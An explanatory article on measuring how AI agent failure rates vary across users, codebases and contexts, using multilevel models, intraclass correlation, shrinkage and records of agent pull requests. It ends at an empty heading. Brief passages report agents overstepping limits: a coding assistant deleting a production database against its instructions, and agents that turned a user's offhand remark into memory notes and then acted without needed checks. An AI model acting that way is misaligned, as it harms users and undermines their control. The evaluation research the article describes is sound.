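# Measuring how AI agent behaviour varies across users, codebases and contexts

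## What an average failure rate can hide

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell, a browser or a code editor, over many steps to do tasks like repairing software, booking travel or updating records. Testers usually measure how often an agent fails by running it on hundreds of tasks and calculating the average failure rate. But an average of 2% doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The agent may fail about 2% of the time in every setting, or it may almost never fail in most settings and fail most of the time in a few. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by measuring how an agent's behaviour varies across users, codebases and contexts.

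An agent can fail on reliability, for example by writing a patch that breaks a program, or on safety. Safety failures include unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions an agent takes on its own that violate norms or the intentions of the people it works for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. The paper also points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

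### Agents, scaffolds, runs and settings

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its state and carries out its actions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms. A failure rate describes a model and its scaffold together, because changing the scaffold can change the rate considerably. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug fixes in Python projects.

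A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the failure rate is the share of runs in which a defined failure occurs. The setting of a run is its user, codebase and other circumstances.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold makes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times before the final message. The model's only information about its surroundings is the text in this growing prompt, so a small difference early on can alter every step after it.

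### How a setting reaches the agent

Two people who type the same request can send the model different prompts, because the prompt also includes details of each user's setup. Bolin explains that before the user's message, Codex inserts a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then any standing instructions from the user's configuration, then the current working directory and the type of shell.

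Projects add their own instructions, mostly in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such a file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects. The median set of instructions was 818 words long, and a tenth were longer than 3,000 words. Different projects' rules sometimes contradict each other. Of the projects with rules about commit messages (the notes that accompany each change), 7.5% forbid crediting an AI there, while 59 projects require it. An agent that always credits itself in commit messages would therefore break the rules in some projects but not in others.

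Agents do not always follow these files. Anthropic says in its documentation that its coding agent, Claude Code, loads them as context at the start of a session but that nothing enforces them. In the experiments in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents ran more tests and used more of a project's own tools when the files were present. Whether the files also help agents succeed more often is disputed. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a small study with at most 17 tasks, Claude's pass rate differed by only a few points with and without the instructions in its prompt. A setting can evidently change what an agent does without changing the one outcome that a tester scores.

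Other details enter an agent's context by accident. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test meant to find out whether agents would choose Azure, the company's cloud service, unprompted. The test machine's user name was "azureuser", which appeared in every file path and error message, and the agent picked Azure. In folders with names like "poc", for proof of concept, agents skipped authentication and simplified their error handling. Given the same prompts, several models chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. The article is good evidence that such details can affect agents' behaviour, but it gives no rates, so the size of the effects is unclear.

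*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used controlled experiments to test the effect of stored memory, the notes an agent keeps from one session to the next. Agents first did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user answered with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent usually wrote itself a note, and most of these notes broadened the user's remark into a general rule. The same models then did simulated high-stakes tasks with and without the notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a needed check in under 1% of episodes without the notes and in 66% to 81% with them, depending on the group of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58% of episodes with the notes.

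*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in smaller choices. Across eight models, remembered user traits such as thrift or impatience distorted the parameters of tool calls they were irrelevant to at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. Both teams designed their tasks to bring out the failure, so these rates do not show how often it occurs in ordinary work, but they do give an idea of how much the same model's failure rate can differ between two users.

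### Two ways to arrive at 2%

Suppose a company runs an agent in 100 codebases, equally often in each. In 98 of them the agent fails in 0.5% of runs. In the other two it fails in 75.5%. The average is

(98 × 0.5% + 2 × 75.5%) / 100 = (49% + 151%) / 100 = 2%.

A second company runs a different agent, which fails in 2% of runs in every codebase. Each company should expect about 200 failures over 10,000 runs, so the agents look identical on a chart of the overall rate.

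The two companies still have different problems. At the first, about 151 of the 200 failures come from two codebases. It could stop using the agent in those two and avoid three quarters of its failures, or look for whatever sets them apart, perhaps a misleading instruction file. The second company's failures aren't concentrated in a few codebases, so it will have to improve the agent itself. The 2% average is also misleading for nearly everyone at the first company. It is four times the failure rate in the other 98 codebases, and the rate in the two worst is almost forty times the average.

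Testing a sample of codebases may not reveal this. If the first company picks ten of its 100 codebases at random, it has about an 81% chance of missing both bad ones, and its testers would then report a failure rate near 0.5%.

The gap between 0.5% and 75.5% is about as large as the one Liang and colleagues produced in Sonnet 4.6 with a short note. Finding out how often real deployments resemble the first company's would require records of real coding sessions.

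### The average depends on the mix

For any division of runs into groups, the overall failure rate p is the sum of the group rates, each multiplied by the group's share of all runs:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the failure rate in group k and wₖ is that group's share, and the shares add up to 1. If the shares change, p can change even when every group's rate stays the same.

An agent might fail in 1% of runs on new projects and 10% of runs on production systems, the software that a business depends on day to day. On a benchmark made up of 90% new projects and 10% production systems, its average failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If a firm then deploys the agent where 30% of the work is on new projects and 70% is on production systems, the average rises to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%. The agent is no worse at either kind of work and the benchmark contained no error, so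 the increase comes entirely from the different mix of work.

Actual benchmarks have lopsided mixes of tasks. Brand and Denain counted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django, and over 80% from five projects. OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark for a different reason. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, meaning that benchmark material has appeared in models' training data. A new set of tasks would remove the contamination but would still have its own mix.

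One remedy is to keep the group rates and change the weights. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes replacing the equal weights that benchmarks commonly give to tasks with weights that match deployment, and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) develops estimators for such a score. The method requires two conditions. First, within each group the agent must behave in deployment as it did in the benchmark, so that only the mix differs. If the benchmark's "production systems" are easier to handle than the firm's, 7.3% is too optimistic. Second, every kind of case in the deployment must occur somewhere in the benchmark, because reweighting cannot supply a rate that nobody has measured. This second condition is hard to meet. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists things that public coding benchmarks leave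 out altogether, including a firm's private code libraries and its own instruction files.

### Chance, level and effect

When someone reports that an agent "behaves differently" in two codebases, the phrase can mean any of three things.

Three failures in one codebase and none in another may be due to chance, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one model was run five times on 32 test points. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

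It may be a difference in level, where the failure rate itself really differs between settings, like the 1% and 10% above. Or it may be a difference in effect, where a treatment changes the outcome more in some settings than in others. Statisticians call this treatment effect heterogeneity. A treatment is a deliberate change whose effect someone wants to measure, such as a new model, a new instruction or access to AI.

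A team may know that an agent fails more often on production systems than on new projects without knowing whether a given fix will help more there. For example, an instruction might lower the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% on new projects and from 10% to 9.5% on production systems. The effect is half a percentage point in both, but the instruction cuts failures by half on new projects and by only 5% on production systems. Anyone who reports a difference in effect therefore has to say whether they are comparing percentage points or proportions.

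There is already evidence that access to AI affects people unevenly. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose productivity rose by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers. The most experienced gained little, and the quality of their work occasionally fell.

### Defining a treatment effect

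The standard definition of a treatment's effect uses potential outcomes. A run's outcome, Y, is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. Y(1) is the outcome the run would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have without it. The effect on that run is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because the run takes place either with the treatment or without it. But if a tester assigns the treatment at random, the treated and untreated runs are alike on average, and the difference between their failure rates estimates the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over all the runs of interest.

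The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same average among cases that share given characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X might be the type of project, the user's experience or the presence of a memory note. Suppose a firm considers replacing the model in its agent, with these results:

| | Failure rate, old model | Failure rate, new model | Effect (percentage points) |
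|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | 1% | 2% | +1 |
| Production systems | 10% | 4% | −6 |
| Benchmark average (90/10 mix) | 1.9% | 2.2% | +0.3 |
| Deployment average (30/70 mix) | 7.3% | 3.4% | −3.9 |

The CATE is +1 point for new projects and −6 points for production systems. The average effect is a weighted sum of the two, so, like the failure rate, it depends on the mix of projects. Here the mix even determines its sign. If the firm relied on the benchmark, it would reject a model that would more than halve its failures. A CATE is still an average, so some production systems may do worse under the new model even though the group does better overall.

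Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, come close to observing both potential outcomes. They made altered copies of 618 tasks, keeping the instruction and the correct end state but adding everyday hazards to the surroundings, such as an acquaintance's message asking for something the user did not want, or a tool that fails without reporting whether its action went through. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all the hazards present, an average effect of −38.2 points. The effect of each hazard varied by model, with weaker models losing the most points to the ambiguous tool failure and stronger ones to instructions from people other than the user.

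Medicine has dealt with this problem for much longer, so many of the methods come from there. A clinical trial yields an average effect, but a doctor has to treat one patient, whose response may differ from the average. *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects* (Gabler, Duan and colleagues, 2009) surveyed how well medical journals handled such differences. According to *Understanding heterogeneity of treatment effect in critical care trials*, a good average result may reflect a large benefit to a few patients and no benefit, or even harm, to most. The average effect can also be near zero, however large the trial, because half the patients gain exactly as much as the other half lose. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* uses this case to argue for richer models of individual patients. A team deciding whether to use an agent on its one codebase is in much the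 same position as the doctor, except that it can copy the codebase and run the agent on the copies, with and without the change being tested, as many times as its budget allows.

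## Telling real differences from chance

Suppose a team runs an agent 20 times in each of 50 codebases, and the agent's true failure rate is 5% in all of them. The observed failure rates will still differ. The chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 18 codebases will show a failure rate of zero, while others will show 10% or 15%.

| Failures in 20 runs | Observed failure rate | Expected number of codebases |
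|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 3 or more | 15% or more | 3.8 |

The team would probably search the four or so codebases in the bottom row for a cause, even though their higher failure rates are due to chance. If it ran the agent another 20 times in each, their combined failure rate would drop back to around 5%, and any fix the team had made in the meantime would seem to have worked. There is also a 55% chance that at least one codebase shows four or more failures, a rate of at least 20%.

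Chance produces a predictable amount of spread. If every codebase has the true failure rate p and gets n runs, the variance of the observed rates is about p(1 − p)/n. Here that is 0.05 × 0.95/20 = 0.0024, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 4.9 percentage points. With 50 codebases, an observed standard deviation of roughly 4 to 6 points is no evidence of real differences. If the team observed a standard deviation of 8 points, the variance would be 0.0064. Subtracting the 0.0024 due to chance leaves 0.0040, so the true rates would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The more elaborate methods below refine this subtraction.

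### How much agents vary from run to run

A language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same prompt can soon diverge.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary when the same agent repeats the benchmark. It combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly the model draws tokens), and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Someone who ran the benchmark once before a change and once after could easily see a gain of two or three points that the change did not cause.

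Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, although in theory it should make a model deterministic. The software that serves the model still introduces small differences, for example through rounding and batching requests. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in Django, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. The first run looked only in the file where the model had predicted the bug would be, and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

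These standard deviations describe an average over 500 tasks, which cancels out much of the noise. Results on any single task vary far more. DeepSWE-preview, one of the coding models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved more than a third of the tasks on some attempts but not others.

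Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found similar instability in scientific work. Their agents had to find and operate a specialised model, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. The researchers ran 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished within its time limit in some runs but not others. That share ranged from 18% on the most stable task to 72% on the least stable, so a team cannot apply a noise estimate from one kind of work to another.

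### Splitting the variance

A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical or mixed-effects model, separates this noise from real differences between groups. The groups can be codebases, users or tasks. It describes the outcome of run i in group j as a sum of three parts:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The first part, μ, is the overall mean. The second, uⱼ, is the group's offset, the amount by which its true average lies above or below μ. The third, eᵢⱼ, is whatever remains, meaning the variation between runs in the same group. The offsets have variance τ² and the remainders have variance σ². The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

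ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The ICC is also the correlation between two runs from the same group, such as a codebase. If it is 0, knowing which codebase a run came from does not help predict its outcome, and if it is 1, all runs in a codebase end the same way.

The ICC separates the two companies that had the same 2% failure rate. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the total variance is p(1 − p) = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 at both. At the company where 98 codebases had a rate of 0.5% and two had 75.5%, the variance between codebases is

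τ² = 0.98 × (0.005 − 0.02)² + 0.02 × (0.755 − 0.02)² = 0.0110

so the ICC is 0.0110/0.0196 = 0.56. At the company where every codebase had the same rate, it is 0.

For agents, the share of variance that lies between groups is often high when the groups are tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks. The variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so the share between tasks was 0.143/0.183 = 0.78. The other 22% came from chance differences between runs of the same task. Most of this run-to-run variation came from a minority of tasks. On a scale where a full pass is 1, the standard deviation across repeats was 0.007 for the median task, but 0.350 for the tasks whose result moved between pass, partial credit and failure. The agent passed 24 tasks at least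 once, but only 12 of them every time.

Five runs are too few to identify unstable tasks reliably. Sediqin and colleagues found that 25.3% of the 87 tasks changed category across repeats. In a separate set of repeats on 50 of the same tasks, with the same configuration, 46.0% did. A random draw of 50 should have contained about 13 unstable tasks, but this one had 23.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used many more repeats, 64 per question for most agents. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly and had an ICC of 0.30, meaning that about 70% of the variance came from the agent's inconsistency on the same question. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, with an ICC of 0.63. ICC estimates stabilised after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured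 tasks, but took at least 32 on complex reasoning.

Their formula uses the variance of the group averages as τ². That variance also includes chance variation, so an accurate estimate has to subtract σ²/n, as in the calculation for the 50 codebases. Skipping the subtraction makes little difference with 64 runs per question. But with 20 runs in each of 50 identical codebases, the formula would give an ICC of about 0.05 when the true value is zero.

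Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This seems wrong as a general rule. An agent that always passes half of its tasks and always fails the rest has an ICC of 1. If an update made it pass every task 95% of the time, the ICC would fall to 0, though the agent would be much better. A low ICC can mean that an agent is erratic or that the groups are alike, and the paper acknowledges the second possibility.

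It therefore helps to look at the two variances separately as well as at their ratio. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote for the US standards institute, gives an example from ordinary question answering. A set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more between questions, and less between attempts at the same question, than on the logic problems. A developer could improve the table score by finding the hard questions, while inconsistency between attempts does more to lower the logic score.

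### Yes-or-no outcomes

Modelling a failure rate as a mean plus an offset does not work well, because the sum can fall below 0% or above 100%. The company with two bad codebases has a mean failure rate of 2% and a standard deviation between codebases of 10.5 points. If the offsets followed a normal distribution, about 42% of its codebases would have a failure rate below zero.

Statisticians avoid this by adding the offset to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of to the rate itself. A rate of 5% has odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of −2.94. The logistic multilevel model is

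ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = β + uⱼ, where uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

and each run in group j fails with probability pⱼ. Suppose that β is −2.94 and τ is 1. A codebase one standard deviation above the middle has log-odds of −1.94, which is a failure rate of 12.5%. One standard deviation below, the log-odds are −3.94 and the rate is 1.9%. However large the offset, the rate stays between 0% and 100%. The steps upward are larger in percentage points than the steps downward, so the average over all codebases is about 7.3% even though the middle one fails 5% of the time.

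This model has no separate σ² to estimate, since the randomness of a yes-or-no outcome follows from its probability. To calculate an ICC, statisticians imagine that each run has a hidden continuous score and fails when the score crosses a threshold. In the logistic model, the random part of that score has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so

ICC = τ² / (τ² + π²/3) = 1/4.29 = 0.23

The ICC of the same codebases would be only about 0.075 if it were calculated directly from the zeros and ones, as it was for the two companies. Both figures are correct on their own scale, but anyone comparing ICCs from two studies has to check that both studies used the same scale.

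### Shrinkage

The multilevel model also gives a better estimate for each codebase. Suppose an agent fails in 3 of 20 runs in one codebase. The observed rate is 15%, but if most codebases are near 5%, part of the excess is probably due to chance. Shrinkage moves the estimate toward the overall average, and moves it further when the codebase has fewer runs.

The arithmetic is easiest with a Beta distribution, which describes how true rates between 0 and 1 are spread across codebases. Beta(1, 19) has a mean of 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. Used as a prior, meaning a description of the plausible rates before any runs in this codebase, it has the same effect as 20 earlier runs with one failure. After y failures in n new runs, the estimate is

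(1 + y) / (20 + n)

For 3 failures in 20 runs, this gives 4/40 = 10%. A codebase with no failures in 20 runs gets 1/40 = 2.5%, which is more sensible than zero. With 30 failures in 200 runs, the observed rate is also 15%, but the estimate is 31/220 = 14.1%, because 200 runs outweigh the prior. Twenty runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the prior is right, there is a 95% probability that the true rate for the codebase with 3 failures is between about 3% and 21%.

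How strongly the estimate is pulled toward the overall rate depends on how much codebases really differ. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the ICC on the scale of zeros and ones is 1/(a + b + 1), which is about 0.05 for Beta(1, 19). If the ICC were 0.5 with the same mean, the prior would carry as much weight as a single run and the estimate would be 14.5%. If the ICC were 0, the estimate would be 5% whatever happened in this codebase. A team should therefore estimate the prior from data, for example by fitting a multilevel model to all its codebases, which estimates the overall rate, the spread and the individual rates together.

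*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing evaluations with several layers, such as repeated attempts at tasks that belong to subdomains and domains. It is also intended for small samples, including those with fewer than 20 data points, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. The user specifies a logistic multilevel model and priors for its mean and spread. The software then draws thousands of parameter combinations that fit both the data and the priors, and reports the range of plausible values for each group. It does this in four separate chains, and the user must check that the chains agree before relying on the result.

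One of the paper's examples shows that the method also changes the overall average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, which is close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. The multilevel model's overall estimate is midway between the two scores, with a wide interval. Which average is appropriate depends on the purpose, since the pooled average describes this collection of questions, while the multilevel estimate treats coding and reasoning as two examples of what the model might have to do.

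### When more tasks do not help

The analysis so far has grouped runs in only one way, but an agent's result can depend on the model, the scaffold, the task and combinations of them. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, extends the split of variance to several such sources. The tester must also state what conclusion the result should support, because the same variation can count as signal for one conclusion and noise for another.

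Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to 22 agent benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from a collection called Harbor Index. Suppose the aim is to rank language models, whichever scaffold they run in. If testers try every model on t tasks with s scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s))

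V(model) is the variance of the models' average ability, which is the signal. V(model × task) measures how much some models do better on particular tasks, and V(model × scaffold) measures how much some do better in particular scaffolds. V(rest) is the remaining noise. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores reflect only lasting differences between models, and a reliability of 0 would mean that they reflect none. The formula omits differences in task difficulty that affect every model equally, because they do not change the models' order.

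In a made-up example, the first three variances are each 1 and the rest is 3.29. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.03) = 0.64. With infinitely many tasks, every term divided by t disappears, but the 0.5 from the scaffolds remains, so the reliability only rises to 1/1.5 = 0.67. Testing six scaffolds on the original 50 tasks would raise it from 0.64 to 0.83.

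If the aim is instead to choose a complete agent, the thing to rank is a model and scaffold together. A scaffold that suits one model particularly well is then a genuine advantage of that pair:

(V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(model × scaffold)) / (the same sum + (V(model × task) + V(scaffold × task) + V(rest))/t)

If V(scaffold) is 0.5 and V(scaffold × task) is 1, the reliability with 50 tasks is 2.5/2.61 = 0.96, so the same benchmark is good for ranking complete agents but mediocre for ranking models.

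Hardy and colleagues found this gap on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75.

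A codebase can replace a scaffold in these formulas. A team that runs an agent thousands of times in three codebases will know the failure rates there precisely but still know little about a fourth, so how it divides its runs among codebases matters as well as the total number. This is not a problem if the team only wants to use the agent in those three. NIST draws the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and two language models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second.

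The grading method can impose a similar limit. Testers often have another language model judge whether an outcome was safe or correct. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a test in which three such judges rated 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated average, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Adding responses does not correct for a judge that is too lenient overall. A team that uses one judge for half of its codebases and a different one for the other half might therefore mistake a difference between the judges for a difference between the codebases.

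### Where the assumptions fail

Multilevel models usually give narrower margins of error than simple averages, but they need more assumptions. One is that the groups are exchangeable, which means the team has no prior reason to expect a higher rate in one than in another. Codebases often violate this. If an agent fails 1% of the time in new projects and 10% in production systems, shrinking all the rates toward a common average makes the production systems look safer than they are and the new projects look worse. The team can correct this by adding project type to the model, so that each codebase shrinks toward the average for its own type. This works only for differences that the team knows about and has recorded.

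The models also assume that runs in the same group are independent after adjusting for the group's offset. Near-copies of one task violate this assumption, because an agent that fails one tends to fail the others. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped test prompts by similarity of meaning and estimated the number of groups from the data. They tested two small language models on four sets of adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad behaviour. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Twenty runs on close variants of one request may therefore provide no more information than four or five runs on different requests.

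The assumption of normally distributed offsets works poorly when an agent does fine in most places and fails badly in a few, which is the case that matters most for safety. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On most tasks, either all five runs succeeded or all five failed. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run but never fixed the bug, and the five wrong patches for a task tended to resemble one another. A normal distribution has most of its mass in the middle, so it poorly describes results clustered at the two extremes, even on the log-odds scale.

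This can go wrong for the company with two bad codebases. Suppose its agent fails in 15 of 20 runs in one of them. With the Beta(1, 19) prior, the estimate would be 16/40 = 40%, far below the true 75.5%. The company could use a Beta prior that matches its actual mean and variance, but the two extreme codebases make that prior so wide that it counts for less than one run and would hardly correct the estimates for the others. About nine of the 98 good codebases will have at least one failure in 20 runs by chance, and one with a single failure would keep an estimate of 4.9%, ten times its true rate. A mixture of two distributions, one for ordinary codebases and one for bad ones, would fit better, but the company would have to suspect that there are two kinds. Plotting the raw rates before fitting anything is a quick way to check.

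Even when the distribution has the right shape, a team needs many groups to estimate its width. Suppose the offsets are normal and the team knows each group's true average exactly. With 50 groups, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.84 to 1.25 times the observed standard deviation. With three groups, it runs from about half to more than six times, and with two groups the upper end is about 32 times. Each benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds, so Hardy and colleagues describe their scaffold findings for single benchmarks as weaker than the pooled ones. Their data also contain few repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, so the analysis cannot separate run-to-run noise from a model, scaffold and task that happen to work well together.

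With so few groups, the prior for τ can determine the result. In the example with coding and reasoning questions, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the spread between domains is typically around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. The two domains differed by about 1.8. Thousands of answers were enough to override the prior, but with ten runs in each domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates close together. A team with little data should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider prior and check whether its conclusion changes.

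Real differences between codebases are hardest to detect when failures are rare. If an agent fails once in a thousand runs, a team with 50 codebases and 20 runs in each should expect one failure in total. The codebase where it occurs will have an observed failure rate of 5%, and the other 49 will have a rate of zero. The data would look the same whether the risk is equal everywhere or confined to that one codebase. The team can't distinguish these cases with any statistical model until there are enough failures to see whether they recur in the same codebase.

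## What records of real use show about codebases and users

Researchers need many runs in each of many codebases to see whether failures recur in the same ones. Such records now exist because coding agents work in thousands of public repositories (stores of a project's code and its full history) and some developers publish their sessions. The records show large differences between repositories and between users. How much of this comes from the agents' behaviour is harder to establish, because nearly every recorded outcome also depends on how people responded to what the agent did.

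### Pull requests from agents and people

An agent often delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone then merges into the project or closes. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) used multilevel models to measure how much the outcome of these pull requests depends on the repository. The data come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Russo started with the 33,596 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), then kept only those in the 404 repositories that had received at least ten.

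The main outcome is resolution time, the number of hours until someone merges or closes the pull request. Resolution times run from seconds to weeks, so the model uses their logarithm. The ICC is the share of variance that lies between repositories. Suppose one repository resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another after 20, 40 and 80. The typical times differ by a factor of 20, but the longest time in each repository is only four times the shortest, so the ICC is about 0.9. If the longest time in each were fifty times the shortest and the typical times still differed by a factor of 20, the ICC would fall to about 0.5.

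In the real data, the ICC was 0.50 before any adjustment. Some of this could be because repositories receive different kinds of work, so Russo adjusted for the size, type and date of each change, the agent, whether anyone reviewed or commented, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, size and age. After this adjustment, the ICC was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.52) in the 392 repositories with complete information. The size and age of the codebase explained less than 1% of the differences that remained after adjusting for the other attributes, so a team could not have used size and age to predict which repositories would be slow.

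Repositories also differ in how they handle people's contributions, for example because some maintainers are slow. Russo compared the two in 280 repositories, using 10,623 pull requests from agents and 36,102 from people:

| Resolution time, log scale | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between repositories | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Variance within repositories | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| ICC | 0.30 | 0.17 |

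The variance between repositories is 1.76 times as large for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). Where waits last several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average typically takes about 2.8 times as long as the average one with an agent's pull request, and about 2.2 times as long with a person's. The agents' ICC is lower here than 0.39 because this comparison uses at most the 200 latest pull requests per repository and adjusts for fewer attributes.

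Rejection, meaning closure without a merge, is closer to a failure than a long wait is. Its ICC was 0.27 for agents and 0.13 for people, on the scale of the logistic model. If a repository in the middle of the range rejected 20% of both kinds of pull request, repositories one standard deviation to either side would reject 8% and 43% of agents' pull requests, compared with 11% and 34% of people's.

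### What the repository contributes

All of these outcomes depend on more than what the agent did. The same patch might wait two minutes in a repository whose owner launched the agent and merges whatever it produces, and a week in one where volunteers review every change. Of the agent pull requests that were merged, more than half were merged within six minutes of being opened. Projects merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

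Russo found few traces of such practices. Only 7 of 316 repositories had a written policy on contributions from agents. The project role of the developer who launched the agent accounted for about a tenth of the differences between repositories in rejection rates and almost none of the differences in resolution time. Unwritten habits, merge permissions and automation could still explain a good deal, but they aren't visible in public records.

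The ICC for the number of changed lines in a pull request was 0.10 higher for agents than for people, close to the gap of 0.13 for resolution time. A pull request's initial size is set before any reviewer sees it, so some of the extra variation between repositories probably exists before review starts. Agents may work differently in different codebases, or their users may give them different jobs. This weakens the case that reviewers treat agents less uniformly than people, and it is mild evidence that agents' own output varies by codebase.

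Removing a single repository lowers the ICC from 0.39 to 0.31. Removing a different one instead lowers it to 0.36, and removing any of the remaining 390 changes it by less than 0.01. In addition, 285 of the 392 repositories received pull requests from only one of the five agents. The model adjusts for each agent's average, but for these repositories it can't separate the repository's difficulty from a poor fit between the repository and the agent. The ICC was 0.21 in the 107 repositories with more than one agent, compared with 0.47 in the others.

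### What developers object to

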